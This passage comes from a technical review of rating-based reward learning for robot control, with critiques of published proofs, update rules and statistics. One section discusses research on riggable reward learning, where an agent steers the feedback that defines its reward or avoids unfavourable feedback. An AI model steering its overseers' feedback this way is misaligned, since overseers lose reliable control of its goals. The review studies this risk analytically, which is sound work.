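Kharyal and colleagues prove a second theorem for soft ranks that may differ from the exact ones by up to $\epsilon$. If the order is right, each rank misses its class by at most $\epsilon$, so the loss is at most $\epsilon^2$. If the order is wrong, at least two trajectories have exact ranks that are off by 1 or more. Their soft ranks are then off by at least $1-\epsilon$, which makes the loss at least $2(1-\epsilon)^2/n$. As long as this exceeds $\epsilon^2$, a loss of $\epsilon^2$ or less still identifies the rewards with the right order. Solving for $\epsilon$ gives

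$$\epsilon<\frac{\sqrt{2n}-2}{n-2}=\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt2+\sqrt n}$$

The limit is about 0.41 for four classes. It tightens to 0.29 for twelve, the most that any participant used.

The argument applies to a single draw, but a training program reports the average loss over draws. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the threshold is 0.01. On the same 100 ratings in four classes, a reward could misorder 12 pairs from two neighbouring classes, get everything else right with exact ranks, and have an average loss of 0.0096. This is below the threshold, even though the reward doesn't fit the rated set.

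The soft ranking operator also can't keep its error below the limit for every reward. If we multiply a reward that fits by a tiny positive number, it still fits, but its returns become almost equal. With four classes, all the soft ranks are then close to 1.5, and the loss is about 1.25. The set of zero-loss rewards is therefore no longer complete with this operator, since it contains only rewards that separate neighbouring classes by at least $s$. The more useful half of the theorem still holds, because soft ranks never reverse the order of the returns, so zero loss still means that the order is right. A reward excluded for its small scale can be brought into the set by multiplying it by a large enough constant.

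To support the assumption of exact ranks, Kharyal and colleagues print the operator's output for ten lists of ten random numbers between 0 and 100, with a strength of 0.065. The ranks are whole numbers. But neighbouring numbers in such lists are typically about nine apart, more than a hundred times the strength, whereas the experiments use a strength of 1 on returns whose scale the network sets. In a more informative test on a simulated double pendulum, 83% of the runs with strengths between 0.065 and 1 produced a successful policy. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on a finely tuned strength, though it doesn't show how accurate the ranks were.

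The theorems cover only the ranking loss, but the full objective also penalizes large rewards. If a reward's gaps are just wide enough for zero ranking loss, shrinking the reward slightly lowers the penalty in proportion to the shrinkage, while the ranking loss grows only with the square of the shrinkage. The combined objective is therefore lowest at a reward with some ranking loss left. That reward may well order the classes correctly, but the theorem for exact ranks no longer guarantees it.

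### The comparison with RbRL

Kharyal and colleagues also claim that R4 has an advantage over RbRL. In Proposition 1, they state that the teacher's true reward always minimises R4's loss but does not always minimise RbRL's. The first half follows from the theorem above. They support the second with a counterexample, but its proof contains a mistake.

The proof relies on the claim that RbRL's loss is lowest when every trajectory's rescaled return lies at the midpoint of its class or on one of the class boundaries. It concludes that a true reward that puts every trajectory slightly above the midpoint can't minimise the loss.

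The boundaries between classes don't belong on that list, because White and colleagues' formula makes the two adjacent classes equally probable there. The correct class therefore has a probability of at most one half, and the loss is at least 0.69. The midpoints of the top and bottom classes don't belong on it either, because those classes have no peak. Moving a "good" attempt above the midpoint of its class lowers the loss, so the counterexample fails for that class.

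The conclusion can still be true for a class in the middle. Suppose the teacher rated one attempt "bad", one "neutral" and one "good". Rescaling puts the "bad" attempt at 0 and the "good" one at 1, so only the position of the "neutral" one is left to learn. Suppose the teacher's own reward puts it at 0.8. RbRL refits its boundaries to the returns, so they fall at 0.4 and 0.9. The attempt is then above the midpoint of its class, which is 0.65. The table compares the total loss at 0.8 with the total loss at two other positions. The losses for R4 are calculated from exact ranks, with tied attempts given their average rank.

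| Position of "neutral" | RbRL, $k=30$ | RbRL, $k=1$ | R4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 2.645 | 0 |
| 0.8 (the teacher's reward) | 0.306 | 2.627 | 0 |
| 1.0 (tied with "good") | 1.386 | 2.596 | 0.17 |

With $k=30$, a reward that puts "neutral" at 0.5 has a much lower loss than the teacher's reward. So Proposition 1 is correct, although its proof is flawed. RbRL is biased toward evenly spaced classes, even though the ratings contain no evidence for that spacing.

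The column for $k=1$ is worse for RbRL than anything in the proposition. The loss keeps falling as "neutral" approaches "good", and is lowest when they tie. By symmetry, a tie with "bad" does equally well. The reward that minimises the loss therefore ties two attempts that the teacher rated differently. Rose and colleagues recommend values of $k$ near 1. A rated set larger than these three attempts may behave differently, but the example shows that minimising RbRL's loss doesn't guarantee even the right order.

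With only two classes, as in White and colleagues' user study, there is no middle class. The true reward can still fail to minimise the loss, because the loss keeps falling as the predicted returns of "bad" attempts approach 0 and those of "good" attempts approach 1. But the difference in loss can be negligible. If two "bad" attempts have true returns of 0 and 0.3, and two "good" attempts have 0.7 and 1, the true reward's loss at $k=30$ is only 0.005.

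If the true reward is not a minimiser, the learned reward can favour a different policy. Suppose the table robot can work fast, which clears everything 60% of the time ("good") and breaks a glass the other 40% ("bad"), or carefully, which always leaves half the dishes behind ("neutral"). With "bad" at 0 and "good" at 1, the fast method has an expected return of 0.6, and the careful method's return is the value of "neutral". The teacher's reward puts "neutral" at 0.8 and so favours the careful method, but the reward that RbRL selects at $k=30$ puts it below 0.6 and favours the fast one.

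R4 doesn't solve this, because its loss is zero whether "neutral" is at 0.8, 0.5 or 0.01. By Proposition 1, the teacher's reward is in the set of solutions, but training isn't guaranteed to find it.

### Noisy ratings

Real teachers make mistakes, so Kharyal and colleagues also analyse what R4 does with noisy ratings. Let $\mu(\tau)$ be the average rating that a trajectory would receive if the teacher rated it many times. For a given trajectory, the expected squared gap splits into two parts:

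$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat R(\tau)-c(\tau))^2\big]=\big(\hat R(\tau)-\mu(\tau)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(c(\tau)\big)$$

The reward can't affect the variance, so the loss is lowest when the rank equals the average rating. Kharyal and colleagues conclude that R4 recovers the right order unless noise gives a worse trajectory a higher average rating than a better one. Individual mistakes can be frequent as long as they don't reverse the order of the averages.

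The analysis explicitly sets aside the randomness of the draws. This omission is significant because R4 draws by the class the teacher *gave*, so a mistaken rating in a rare class gets extra weight, as it does with balanced batches.

Suppose the table robot makes 1,000 attempts, of which 800 are bad, 150 neutral and 50 good. In 100 of the bad attempts, a glass breaks where the camera can't see it, and the teacher mistakenly rates these attempts "good" 30% of the time. All the other ratings are correct. The attempts with hidden breakages get an average rating of 0.6, which is below the 1 that neutral attempts get, so according to the analysis the classes should stay in the right order.

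But the teacher has now called 770 attempts "bad" and 80 "good". Hidden breakages make up 70 of the 770, or 9%, and 30 of the 80, or 38%. When a draw includes a hidden breakage, its label is therefore "good" about four times out of five, and its average label across the draws is 1.6. Suppose the reward can't tell the correctly rated hidden breakages from the mistaken ones. With exact ranks, the reward's average loss is 0.27 if it ranks them all below the neutral attempts, and 0.08 if it ranks them between neutral and good. The second order is wrong, but R4 will favor it because its loss is lower.

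Evenly filled classes largely avoid this problem. Kharyal and colleagues used them when they tested R4 with simulated noise, which moved ratings one class up or down with equal probability. This noise also leaves the average rating of a trajectory in a middle class unchanged, so the test was favourable to R4.

For Soft-TAC, Muslimani and colleagues prove a stronger result about noise. In the limit of large $\alpha$, wrong preferences don't change which reward minimises the expected loss, as long as the teacher gets each pair right more than half the time. The proof uses the same symmetry property as the argument for mean absolute error. That argument requires errors to fall evenly on the wrong answers, which is automatic here because a preference has only one wrong answer. The result still assumes that some reward orders every pair correctly. It also concerns the expected loss over all possible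 preferences, so mistakes can still change the learned reward when there are only a few hundred real ones.

### From the rated set to the policy

Both of R4's theorems apply only to the rated set, so a reward with zero loss can still give an enormous return to behaviour that no rated trajectory contains. Kharyal and colleagues describe an extra penalty that would discourage high rewards for state-action pairs outside the rated set, but they did not use it in their experiments.

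The policy doesn't appear in the theorems. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, provide a way to judge whether the theorems need to include it. They point out that several rewards often fit the same data, even when the data is unlimited, and that this is harmless if all those rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. For R4, the condition would be that every reward with zero loss has the same best policies.

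The choice between working fast and working carefully shows that the condition can fail. The teacher has rated all three outcomes and every reward being considered orders them correctly, but the best policy still depends on where "neutral" sits between "bad" and "good". More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would only confirm the order. Skalse and colleagues note that no amount of preference data can distinguish two rewards that produce the same preferences over trajectories.

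Fitting the ratings is enough if nothing in the kitchen is random, the robot always starts from the same position, and the teacher has rated every complete trajectory the robot could produce. A reward with zero loss then gives every "good" trajectory a higher return than any trajectory not rated "good", so the best policy under that reward produces a "good" trajectory if one exists. In their user study, Kharyal and colleagues learned each reward from 100 clips, far fewer than this guarantee requires.

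## How do ratings act on the policy while it trains?

In most rating-based methods, ratings affect the policy only through the learned reward, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. When the table robot pushes a plate off the edge, the algorithm receives a reward for that step, say −0.4, but no information about whether the teacher ever rated something similar.

With offline feedback, the teacher rates a fixed set of clips before policy training starts, and the reward then stays the same. With online feedback, the teacher rates the policy's own behaviour at intervals, and the reward keeps changing.

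### The online loop

Kharyal and colleagues run the online version with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from a large store of past experience called a replay buffer. The loop has five steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program stores each step in the buffer.
2. The program picks 10 or 20 segments of 50 steps each from recent trajectories.
3. The teacher rates them, and they join the rated set.
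4. The program refits the reward to the enlarged rated set.
5. It recalculates the reward of every step in the buffer, and policy training continues.

The fifth step, relabelling, is needed because the buffer holds rewards computed by older versions of the reward network. Suppose the robot slid a plate towards the edge in its first hour and the network gave that step +0.2. After a few "bad" ratings, the network would give the same step −0.6. Without relabelling, SAC would keep learning from the +0.2. Relabelling applies each new rating to all past experience without taking more of the teacher's time.

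The main advantage of the loop is that the rated trajectories change as the policy changes. A policy that maximises a learned reward tends to find whatever behaviour the reward overvalues. If the ratings are offline, nobody sees that behaviour until training is over. In the loop, it soon appears among the recent trajectories, so the teacher can rate it "bad" and the next refit can lower its reward.

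How closely the ratings follow the policy depends on how many there are. Episodes in these benchmark tasks last 1,000 steps, so the 50 most recent trajectories contain 50,000 steps, and ten segments cover 500 of them. The loop doesn't correct anything the policy learns after the last rating session. It can also only show the teacher what the policy already does, so if the table robot never clears the table, the teacher has nothing to rate "good". White and colleagues note that finding good samples takes exploration, and that learning suffers without any.

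### R4's choices within the loop

Kharyal and colleagues collect ratings more often early in training, when the reward network is still close to its random initialization and the agent can learn arbitrary habits from it. Later they collect them less often, so that the policy has time to adapt to each new reward before the teacher rates its behavior again.

To choose segments, the program sorts the 50 most recent trajectories by predicted return, then takes one third of its picks from the top 30% and two thirds from the rest. This barely favours the top, since a uniform draw would take 30% of its picks from there anyway. The main effect is to prevent unlucky draws, which are rare. For example, ten uniform picks would miss the top 15 trajectories entirely about 2% of the time.

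From each chosen trajectory, the program then takes either a random segment or the one with the highest predicted return, with equal probability. This step favours high predicted returns much more than the previous one. That seems a good idea, because a reward that overvalues some behaviour is most likely to do so in the segments with the highest predicted returns.

R4 trains three reward networks independently on the same ratings and gives the agent their average. If all three networks give a "good" attempt a higher return than a "bad" one, so does the average. Each network's output lies between −1 and 1, which limits how much one network can shift the average. But the average hides disagreement. If the networks score an unfamiliar step −0.9, 0 and 0.9, the agent receives 0, the same as if all three had agreed on 0. Most of the methods that Kharyal and colleagues compare with R4 choose segments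 by the model's uncertainty, but R4 does not.

The rating classes also change during training. For the first 40 ratings, the simulated teacher uses narrow classes at the bottom of the scale, where nearly all early behaviour falls, and later it merges them. In a two-legged walking task, the teacher starts with 16 classes, eight of them for returns below 100. After merging there are ten, three of them below 100. The teacher also adds a class if behaviour falls outside the current range. The class thresholds in this task go up to 1,000, the most a whole episode can earn, but a 50-step segment can earn at most 50, so the teacher presumably scales up the segment's return or uses the episode's.

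Old segments don't need new ratings after a merge, because each narrow class fits inside one of the wider ones. Merging discards information, since the reward no longer has to order two poor attempts whose classes were merged, but it also makes R4 give more weight to better behaviour. Each draw takes one trajectory per class, so if every class has members, the share of trajectories with returns below 100 falls from half the draw to 30%.

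Kharyal and colleagues tested the rating schedule and the sampling rule by removing them in three tasks. In two tasks, R4 did about as well without either. One technique alone was enough to maintain performance, and using both gave small but consistent gains. R4's schedule and sampling rule did not improve the competing methods and sometimes made them worse. The researchers did not test the changing classes, so it's unclear whether merging them helps.

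### Can a policy steer its own reward?

In the online loop, the policy's behaviour determines what the teacher rates, and so influences the reward the policy trains on next. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses what can go wrong when an agent learns a reward and maximises it at the same time.

In the running example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as their reward function. Being a banker is easier and gives a reward of 10, while being a doctor gives 1. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child chooses their own reward by choosing whom to ask, and doesn't really learn anything from the answer.

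Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. To define this, write $h$ for a complete history of actions and observations, and consider the reward function that the agent can expect to end up with under policy $\pi$:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\;\mathbb E[R\mid h]$$

The process is unriggable if, from any point in the history onwards, this expectation is the same for every policy. It is uninfluenceable, which is a stronger condition, if the right reward depends only on facts about the environment and the agent's actions only help it discover them. If both parents always agree, the child's question is uninfluenceable.

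The experiment trains agents on a small grid with money one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches, and splits its belief evenly between the two careers if it asks neither. The comparison agent's reward is based on what the mother would say, whether or not it asks her. The experiment treats her answer as correct.

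| What the parents say | What the standard agent does | Value it expects | Its true value | Comparison agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

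In the first case, the agent walks to the mother for an answer it could already predict, although going straight to the money would be better under either reward function. The second case is the most worrying for learning from ratings, because the agent avoids feedback that would make its task harder. In the third case, the process is unriggable but still influenceable, and the agent picks the more convenient source.

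Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, and online rating is such a process. But their agents maximise the reward they will eventually learn and take into account how their own actions will change it, so they have an incentive to rig it. R4's agent lacks that incentive because SAC estimates future return as if the current reward would never change. After relabelling, an action gets no credit for having led the teacher to make the reward more generous. An agent that planned across reward updates would have the incentive.

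A policy can change its own reward for the worse even when nothing in its training rewards it for doing so. For instance, the teacher may mistake some hidden breakages for "good" attempts. The next reward, learned from those ratings, favours hiding breakages, so the policy does it more often and the teacher gives more mistaken ratings.

To prevent an agent from steering the reward it learns, Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward it would have learned by following a fixed default policy. Offline ratings come close to this because the teacher finishes rating before the policy starts to learn. This separation protects the ratings from steering, but it also prevents them from correcting the policy's later mistakes.

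### Using ratings in the policy update

Some methods let feedback act on the policy without going through a reward. An early one is policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013 and Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested with 26 people. The teacher marks individual actions as correct or bad. If $\Delta$ is the number of positive marks minus the number of negative marks for an action in some state, and $C$ is the probability that any one mark is right, then the action is good with probability

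$$P_c(a)=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

The program multiplies $P_c$ by the probability ordinary reinforcement learning assigns to the action, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With $C=0.7$, the value used in the experiments, two negative marks give $P_c=0.16$. Suppose the table robot was equally likely to push a plate or lift it. If pushing has two negative marks and lifting has none, the chance of pushing falls from 50% to 24%.

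In Cederborg and colleagues' experiments with the game Pac-Man, the average score on one board over 1,000 games of learning was 426 without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with human teachers. The simulated teacher gave low ratings to anything outside one winning strategy, whereas people accepted several. The agent also received the game's own reward and would eventually have learned to win without feedback, so the ratings only sped up its learning.

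Rating classes apply to whole segments, so they can't change action probabilities this simply. *RbRL2.0* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a penalty to the policy update, in a method now known as RbRL-KL. The penalty is meant to push the policy away from the failed classes while the policy still maximises the learned reward.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Wu and colleagues summarise the trajectories in each class $i$ by a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, and the current policy's trajectories by another with $\mu_\pi$ and $\Sigma_\pi$. For $d$ features, the divergence between them is

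$$D_{KL}(D_i\,\|\,D_\pi)=\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\pi^{-1}\Sigma_i)+(\mu_\pi-\mu_i)^{\top}\Sigma_\pi^{-1}(\mu_\pi-\mu_i)-d+\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_\pi}{\det\Sigma_i}\Big]$$

The second term measures the distance between the means, and the others compare the spreads. Each class has a weight $\omega_i$, which is 1.0 for the lowest class and then 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06 for the classes above it. Wu and colleagues leave open how best to choose these values. Because the weights are assigned from the lowest class up, the second-best class has a weight of 0.5 on a three-class scale but only 0.06 on a six-class one.

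In the pseudocode, the teacher rates only the initial policy's behaviour. The reward and the failed classes then stay fixed while the policy trains, so the method as written uses offline feedback. Training therefore adjusts the policy relative to mistakes it made before training began.

### The sign of the penalty

The update in the paper is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\Big(\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta\,\hat R\big]-\nabla_\theta\sum_{i=0}^{n-2}\omega_i\,D_{KL}(D_i\,\|\,D_\pi)\Big)$$

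where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update climbs the gradient of the reward *minus* the divergences, so it makes the divergences smaller. A smaller divergence means that the policy resembles the low-rated data more closely, and the largest weight belongs to the worst class. Wu and colleagues intend the reverse, and write that the agent will be "pushed away from samples and its neighboring regions".

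Subtracting a KL term from the objective is the usual way to keep a policy close to another distribution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) both give this form of objective for training language models, where the KL term keeps the policy from straying too far from a trusted reference model. Here the low-rated behaviour takes the place of the reference model. The two distributions appear in the opposite order, but in either order the divergence is zero only when they match.

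The paper's formula for the divergence contains a second misprint. It has $(\mu_i-\mu_\pi)$ on one side of the matrix and $(\mu_\pi-\mu_i)$ on the other, which makes the distance term negative. With the formula as printed, the update pushes the policy's mean away from the failed classes while pulling its spread towards theirs.

The intended sign is clear enough from an earlier paper by the same group, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Failure Under Sparse Reward Environments* (Wu, Siddique and colleagues, 2024), which aims to maximise the dissimilarity between the agent's actions and failed ones. Someone probably copied the minus sign from a loss that the program minimises into a gradient that it climbs. *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) has a similar mismatch. Its loss rewards randomness in the policy, but its printed update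 subtracts it.

It is harder to tell which sign the experiments used. Wu and colleagues' November 2025 revision, *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, still contains the mismatch. White and colleagues' released code reproduces only the original RbRL experiments. RbRL-KL mostly earned higher returns than RbRL in the two harder tasks, which suggests that its code pushes the policy away from failures. But staying close to old data can also stabilize training, so the higher returns don't establish which sign the code used.

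Even with the intended sign, the penalty doesn't push the policy away from each class separately. All the distance terms use the same matrix $\Sigma_\pi^{-1}$, so they combine into a single squared distance from the weighted average of the class means, plus a part that doesn't depend on the policy's mean:

$$\sum_i\omega_i\,\|\mu_\pi-\mu_i\|^2=\Big(\sum_i\omega_i\Big)\|\mu_\pi-\bar\mu\|^2+\text{constant},\qquad \bar\mu=\frac{\sum_i\omega_i\mu_i}{\sum_i\omega_i}$$

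Suppose the only feature is the speed of the robot's arm. "Bad" attempts, in which the robot breaks things, have an average speed of 5. "Neutral" attempts, in which it doesn't finish, average 1, and "good" ones average 2. If "bad" attempts have a weight of 1 and "neutral" ones 0.5, their weighted average $\bar\mu$ is 3.67. The penalty pushes the policy away from this average, so a policy at speed 4 is pushed faster, towards the "bad" attempts. A policy at the ideal speed of 2 is pushed towards 1 and then below it, with a push that grows as the policy gets further from the average, and only the learned reward can hold it at 2.

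### No constraint on the class

Neither R4 nor RbRL-KL requires the policy's rollouts to fall in a given class. Such a requirement might look like this:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[\hat R(\tau)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_\pi\big(c(\tau)\ge m\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

With $m$ set to "neutral" and $\delta=0.05$, the table robot could have at most one "bad" attempt in twenty, however good the others were. RbRL-KL's penalty cannot replace this limit because it compares averages and spreads, so a policy can differ greatly from the failed attempts on average and still break a glass in one of every five rollouts.

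A program can't compute the probability in this constraint from the learned reward alone, because $c(\tau)$ is the teacher's judgment of a new rollout. It would need fresh ratings or a reliable model of that judgment. The online loop collects fresh ratings, but R4 uses them only to refit the reward, and training stops after a fixed one or two million steps regardless of the latest ratings. The proportion of "good" ratings in a session is also a biased estimate of the policy's quality, because half the rated segments are the ones with the highest predicted return in their trajectory.

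## What do experiments with simulated teachers show?

A simulated teacher's ratings are computed from the environment return, so a policy that earns a higher return over a full episode gets the same rating class or a higher one. This makes environment return a fair measure of the policy in these experiments, more so than when a person gives the ratings.

Episode return is still an imperfect measure of the ratings a policy would earn, because the teacher usually rates short segments while the papers report returns for whole episodes. Most of these experiments use the DeepMind Control Suite, a benchmark of simulated robots in which an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step earns at most 1. White and colleagues divide the possible return of a 50-step segment into equal ranges. With three classes, a segment is "bad" below 16.7, "neutral" between 16.7 and 33.3, and "good" above 33.3. A robot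 with an episode return of 600 might earn 30 in each of its twenty segments, which would all be "neutral". It might instead earn 50 in twelve segments, then fall over and earn nothing in the other eight, giving twelve "good" segments and eight "bad" ones.

Averaging the returns also hides the share of rollouts in a low class.

### RbRL and the number of classes

White and colleagues tested RbRL on two of these robots, Walker (two legs) and Quadruped (four legs). The simulated teacher gave 1,000 ratings for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped. The program trained several reward networks and had the teacher rate the segments where their predictions differed most. White and colleagues compared RbRL with a preference-based method and averaged each result over ten runs.

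The number of classes had opposite effects on the two robots. On Walker, returns rose with more classes, and RbRL beat the preference-based method with five or six classes. On Quadruped, RbRL beat that method with two or three classes and did worse with more.

White and colleagues published these results only as curves. Wu and colleagues found much the same pattern when they used RbRL as the baseline for RbRL-KL, the method with a penalty for resembling failed behaviour. The table gives Wu and colleagues' average returns over ten runs, with standard errors.

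| Task | Method | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | RbRL | 163 ± 42 | 239 ± 35 | 205 ± 16 | 235 ± 46 |
| HalfCheetah | RbRL-KL | 201 ± 46 | 227 ± 17 | 183 ± 15 | 206 ± 25 |
| Walker | RbRL | 633 ± 49 | 606 ± 44 | 723 ± 41 | 798 ± 29 |
| Walker | RbRL-KL | 724 ± 31 | 742 ± 51 | 754 ± 33 | 825 ± 26 |
| Quadruped | RbRL | 454 ± 89 | 308 ± 62 | 228 ± 40 | 200 ± 46 |
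| Quadruped | RbRL-KL | 420 ± 44 | 477 ± 70 | 742 ± 51 | 307 ± 76 |

Equal ranges may explain the rise on Walker. With two classes, the only cut is at 25. A robot that lies on the ground and one that shuffles forward for 10 points per segment are both rated "bad", so the ratings can't separate them. With six classes, the lowest cut is at 8.3 and the shuffling robot gets a higher class. This doesn't explain why Quadruped gets worse. White and colleagues suspect that their thresholds suit that robot badly, but they didn't try others.

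In their tuning study, Rose and colleagues varied the teacher's thresholds, the constant $k$ and several settings of the reward network. Performance on Quadruped was better with six classes than with two at every $k$ they tried, the reverse of the original finding. They made few runs, so chance may account for some of this. Either way, it wouldn't be safe to conclude that Quadruped needs few classes, or that any task has a best number of classes independent of the other settings.

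### RbRL-KL and a suspicious entry

RbRL-KL has a higher average than RbRL on Walker with every number of classes. On HalfCheetah, the simplest of the three tasks, it is ahead only with three classes. On Quadruped with three classes, RbRL-KL scores 420 and RbRL scores 454, although Wu and colleagues write that RbRL-KL consistently outperforms RbRL on Walker and Quadruped.

Their later version extends the tests to six tasks, again with three to six classes and ten runs. Its largest reported gain is 226%, on Quadruped with five classes, where the return rises from 227.52 to 742.05. That entry, 742.05 ± 50.99, is identical to the one for Walker with four classes. Two robots are very unlikely to match to the second decimal in both the mean and the standard error, so one entry is probably a copying error. The Quadruped entry is more likely to be wrong, because 742 falls between its neighbours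 in the Walker row but is far above the rest of the Quadruped row.

Wu and colleagues also describe a large advantage for RbRL-KL in the learning curves for this case, so the gain may be real, but its size is unknown. Without the suspicious entry, the largest gain on Quadruped is 55%, with four classes. The seven remaining differences on Walker and Quadruped are each at most about twice their standard error. Six of them favour RbRL-KL, which suggests that the penalty helps on these robots, though by less than the headline figure.

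### Beating the environment's own reward

Wu and colleagues tested their multi-task method, which adds a numerical target to RbRL's loss, on six tasks ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling Quadruped. For each task, they set the teacher's thresholds by hand and tried two to six rating classes. The teacher gave all 2,000 ratings early in the 4 million steps of training.

Wu and colleagues report that the method consistently outperforms RbRL. With a suitable number of classes, it also outperforms PPO, a standard policy-training algorithm, on all six tasks, even though PPO is trained directly on the environment reward, which the experiment uses to measure performance.

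A learned reward can be easier to learn from than the environment reward, even though it can't describe the environment return any better. If the table robot earned points only for a completely clear table, it might never discover how to get any. A learned reward that gave it a few points for each dish it lifted could lead it to clear the table.

The comparison also favours the multi-task method, which has five chances to beat PPO's single result in each task, one for each number of classes. Even if all five settings were equally good, the best of their averages would be expected to lie about 1.2 standard errors above the true value. PPO also ran with the same learning rate and other training settings as the rating-based methods, and different settings might have suited the environment reward better.

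Wang, Ou and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that judging a reward by the performance of the policy trained on it conflates the reward's quality with other factors. PPO's lower scores are a good example, since they make the correct reward look worse than an approximation of it. A high return is therefore good evidence about the policy but weaker evidence about the reward.

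Wu and colleagues also compared their learned weights with equal weights and with each loss on its own. The learned weights did best in most cases, with small exceptions on the pole-balancing task and Walker.

### R4 with offline ratings

Kharyal and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of two losses, those of R4 and RbRL. They trained an agent on the environment reward, stored its trajectories, and had a simulated teacher sort them into four or six classes. Both methods learned a reward from equally sized classes with the same training procedure, so only the loss differed. The researchers then trained a new agent on each learned reward, using five random seeds per method.

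The table gives the final returns with standard deviations. Returns in Reacher are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The last column gives test results for the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns early.

| Task | R4 | RbRL | p, final return | p, area under curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | −19.9 ± 3.5 | −39.1 ± 13.0 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,212 ± 273 | 8,486 ± 1,240 | 0.311 | 0.002 |
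| Half Cheetah | 3,638 ± 1,116 | 1,746 ± 1,380 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

R4 has a better average than RbRL in every task, and its return on Half Cheetah is about twice as high. The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because no task has p below 0.05 on both measures. The main text reports p below 0.03 in all three tasks, but the smallest value for Reacher in the appendix is 0.0398. An earlier version of the paper reported p below 0.05, which agrees with the appendix.

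These conditions are easier than most real ones. The rated trajectories came from an agent that had already learned the task from the hidden reward, so they included good behaviour from the start.

Kharyal and colleagues also added wrong ratings in the double pendulum task, where R4 and RbRL end with similar returns if all the ratings are right. They moved a random share of the trajectories up or down by one rating class. R4's performance fell as more ratings were changed, but with 80% changed it was still comparable to RbRL's with 10%.

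A noise level of 80% is milder than it sounds, because every mistake is off by only one class. If one trajectory belongs to the second of four classes and another to the third, their ratings are still in the right order 68% of the time, tied 16% of the time and reversed 16% of the time. The test shows that R4 tolerates frequent small mistakes, but it doesn't include a teacher who sometimes calls a terrible attempt "good".

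RbRL was tested with the same small mistakes, so its failure at 10% is a real weakness. One possible cause is cross-entropy's steep penalty for improbable ratings, but Kharyal and colleagues did not test this.

Varying the number of classes in Reacher changed R4's learning curves little, but RbRL's depended heavily on the number, as they had on Walker and Quadruped.

### R4 with online ratings

The online experiments cover six tasks and add three preference-based methods to the comparison. PEBBLE relabels past experience after each reward update, as R4 does. SURF uses data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training examples. QPA collects the teacher's preferences about behaviour close to that of the current policy. The table shows the average final return over five runs.

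| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 has the highest average in five tasks. On quadruped-run, RbRL's average is slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.225). R4's lead is most striking on humanoid-stand, where a humanoid robot has to stand up and none of the other methods scores above 30.

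Kharyal and colleagues report that R4's final return is significantly higher than every baseline's in four tasks. They set the significance threshold at p = 0.0125 to account for four comparisons per task. The p-values in the appendix are consistent with this result, but we can reproduce them from the published means and standard deviations only by assuming about 50 observations per method. Each method had five runs, so the tests presumably treat several measurements from one run as independent, which they aren't, because a run that has learned a bad policy will score badly each time.

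This makes a large difference when the averages are close. The reported p-value for R4 against QPA on walker-walk is 0.005. It would be about 0.4 with five observations per method and the same standard deviations.

The tests on the area under the learning curve do fit five runs per method. According to the main text, R4 learns significantly faster than all the baselines in three tasks, but in the appendix only humanoid-stand has p-values below 0.0125 against all four. R4's lead over most baselines is large enough to be convincing without a test, but its lead over QPA on walker-walk is not.

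Some of R4's lead may also come from learning from ratings rather than comparisons. The budget counts one rating as equal to one comparison, so, as Kharyal and colleagues point out, the preference-based methods need the teacher to watch twice as many segments. But each rating can carry more information than a comparison.

The comparison with RbRL doesn't isolate the effect of the loss here either, since R4 also has its own feedback schedule, sampling rule and changing classes. RbRL's return of 77 on walker-walk looks especially low beside the 606 to 798 that Wu and colleagues obtained with it on Walker. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues used PPO, Kharyal and colleagues used SAC, and the set-ups differ in other ways. Still, RbRL can evidently do better on this robot under other conditions.

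### Grading the finished policies by class

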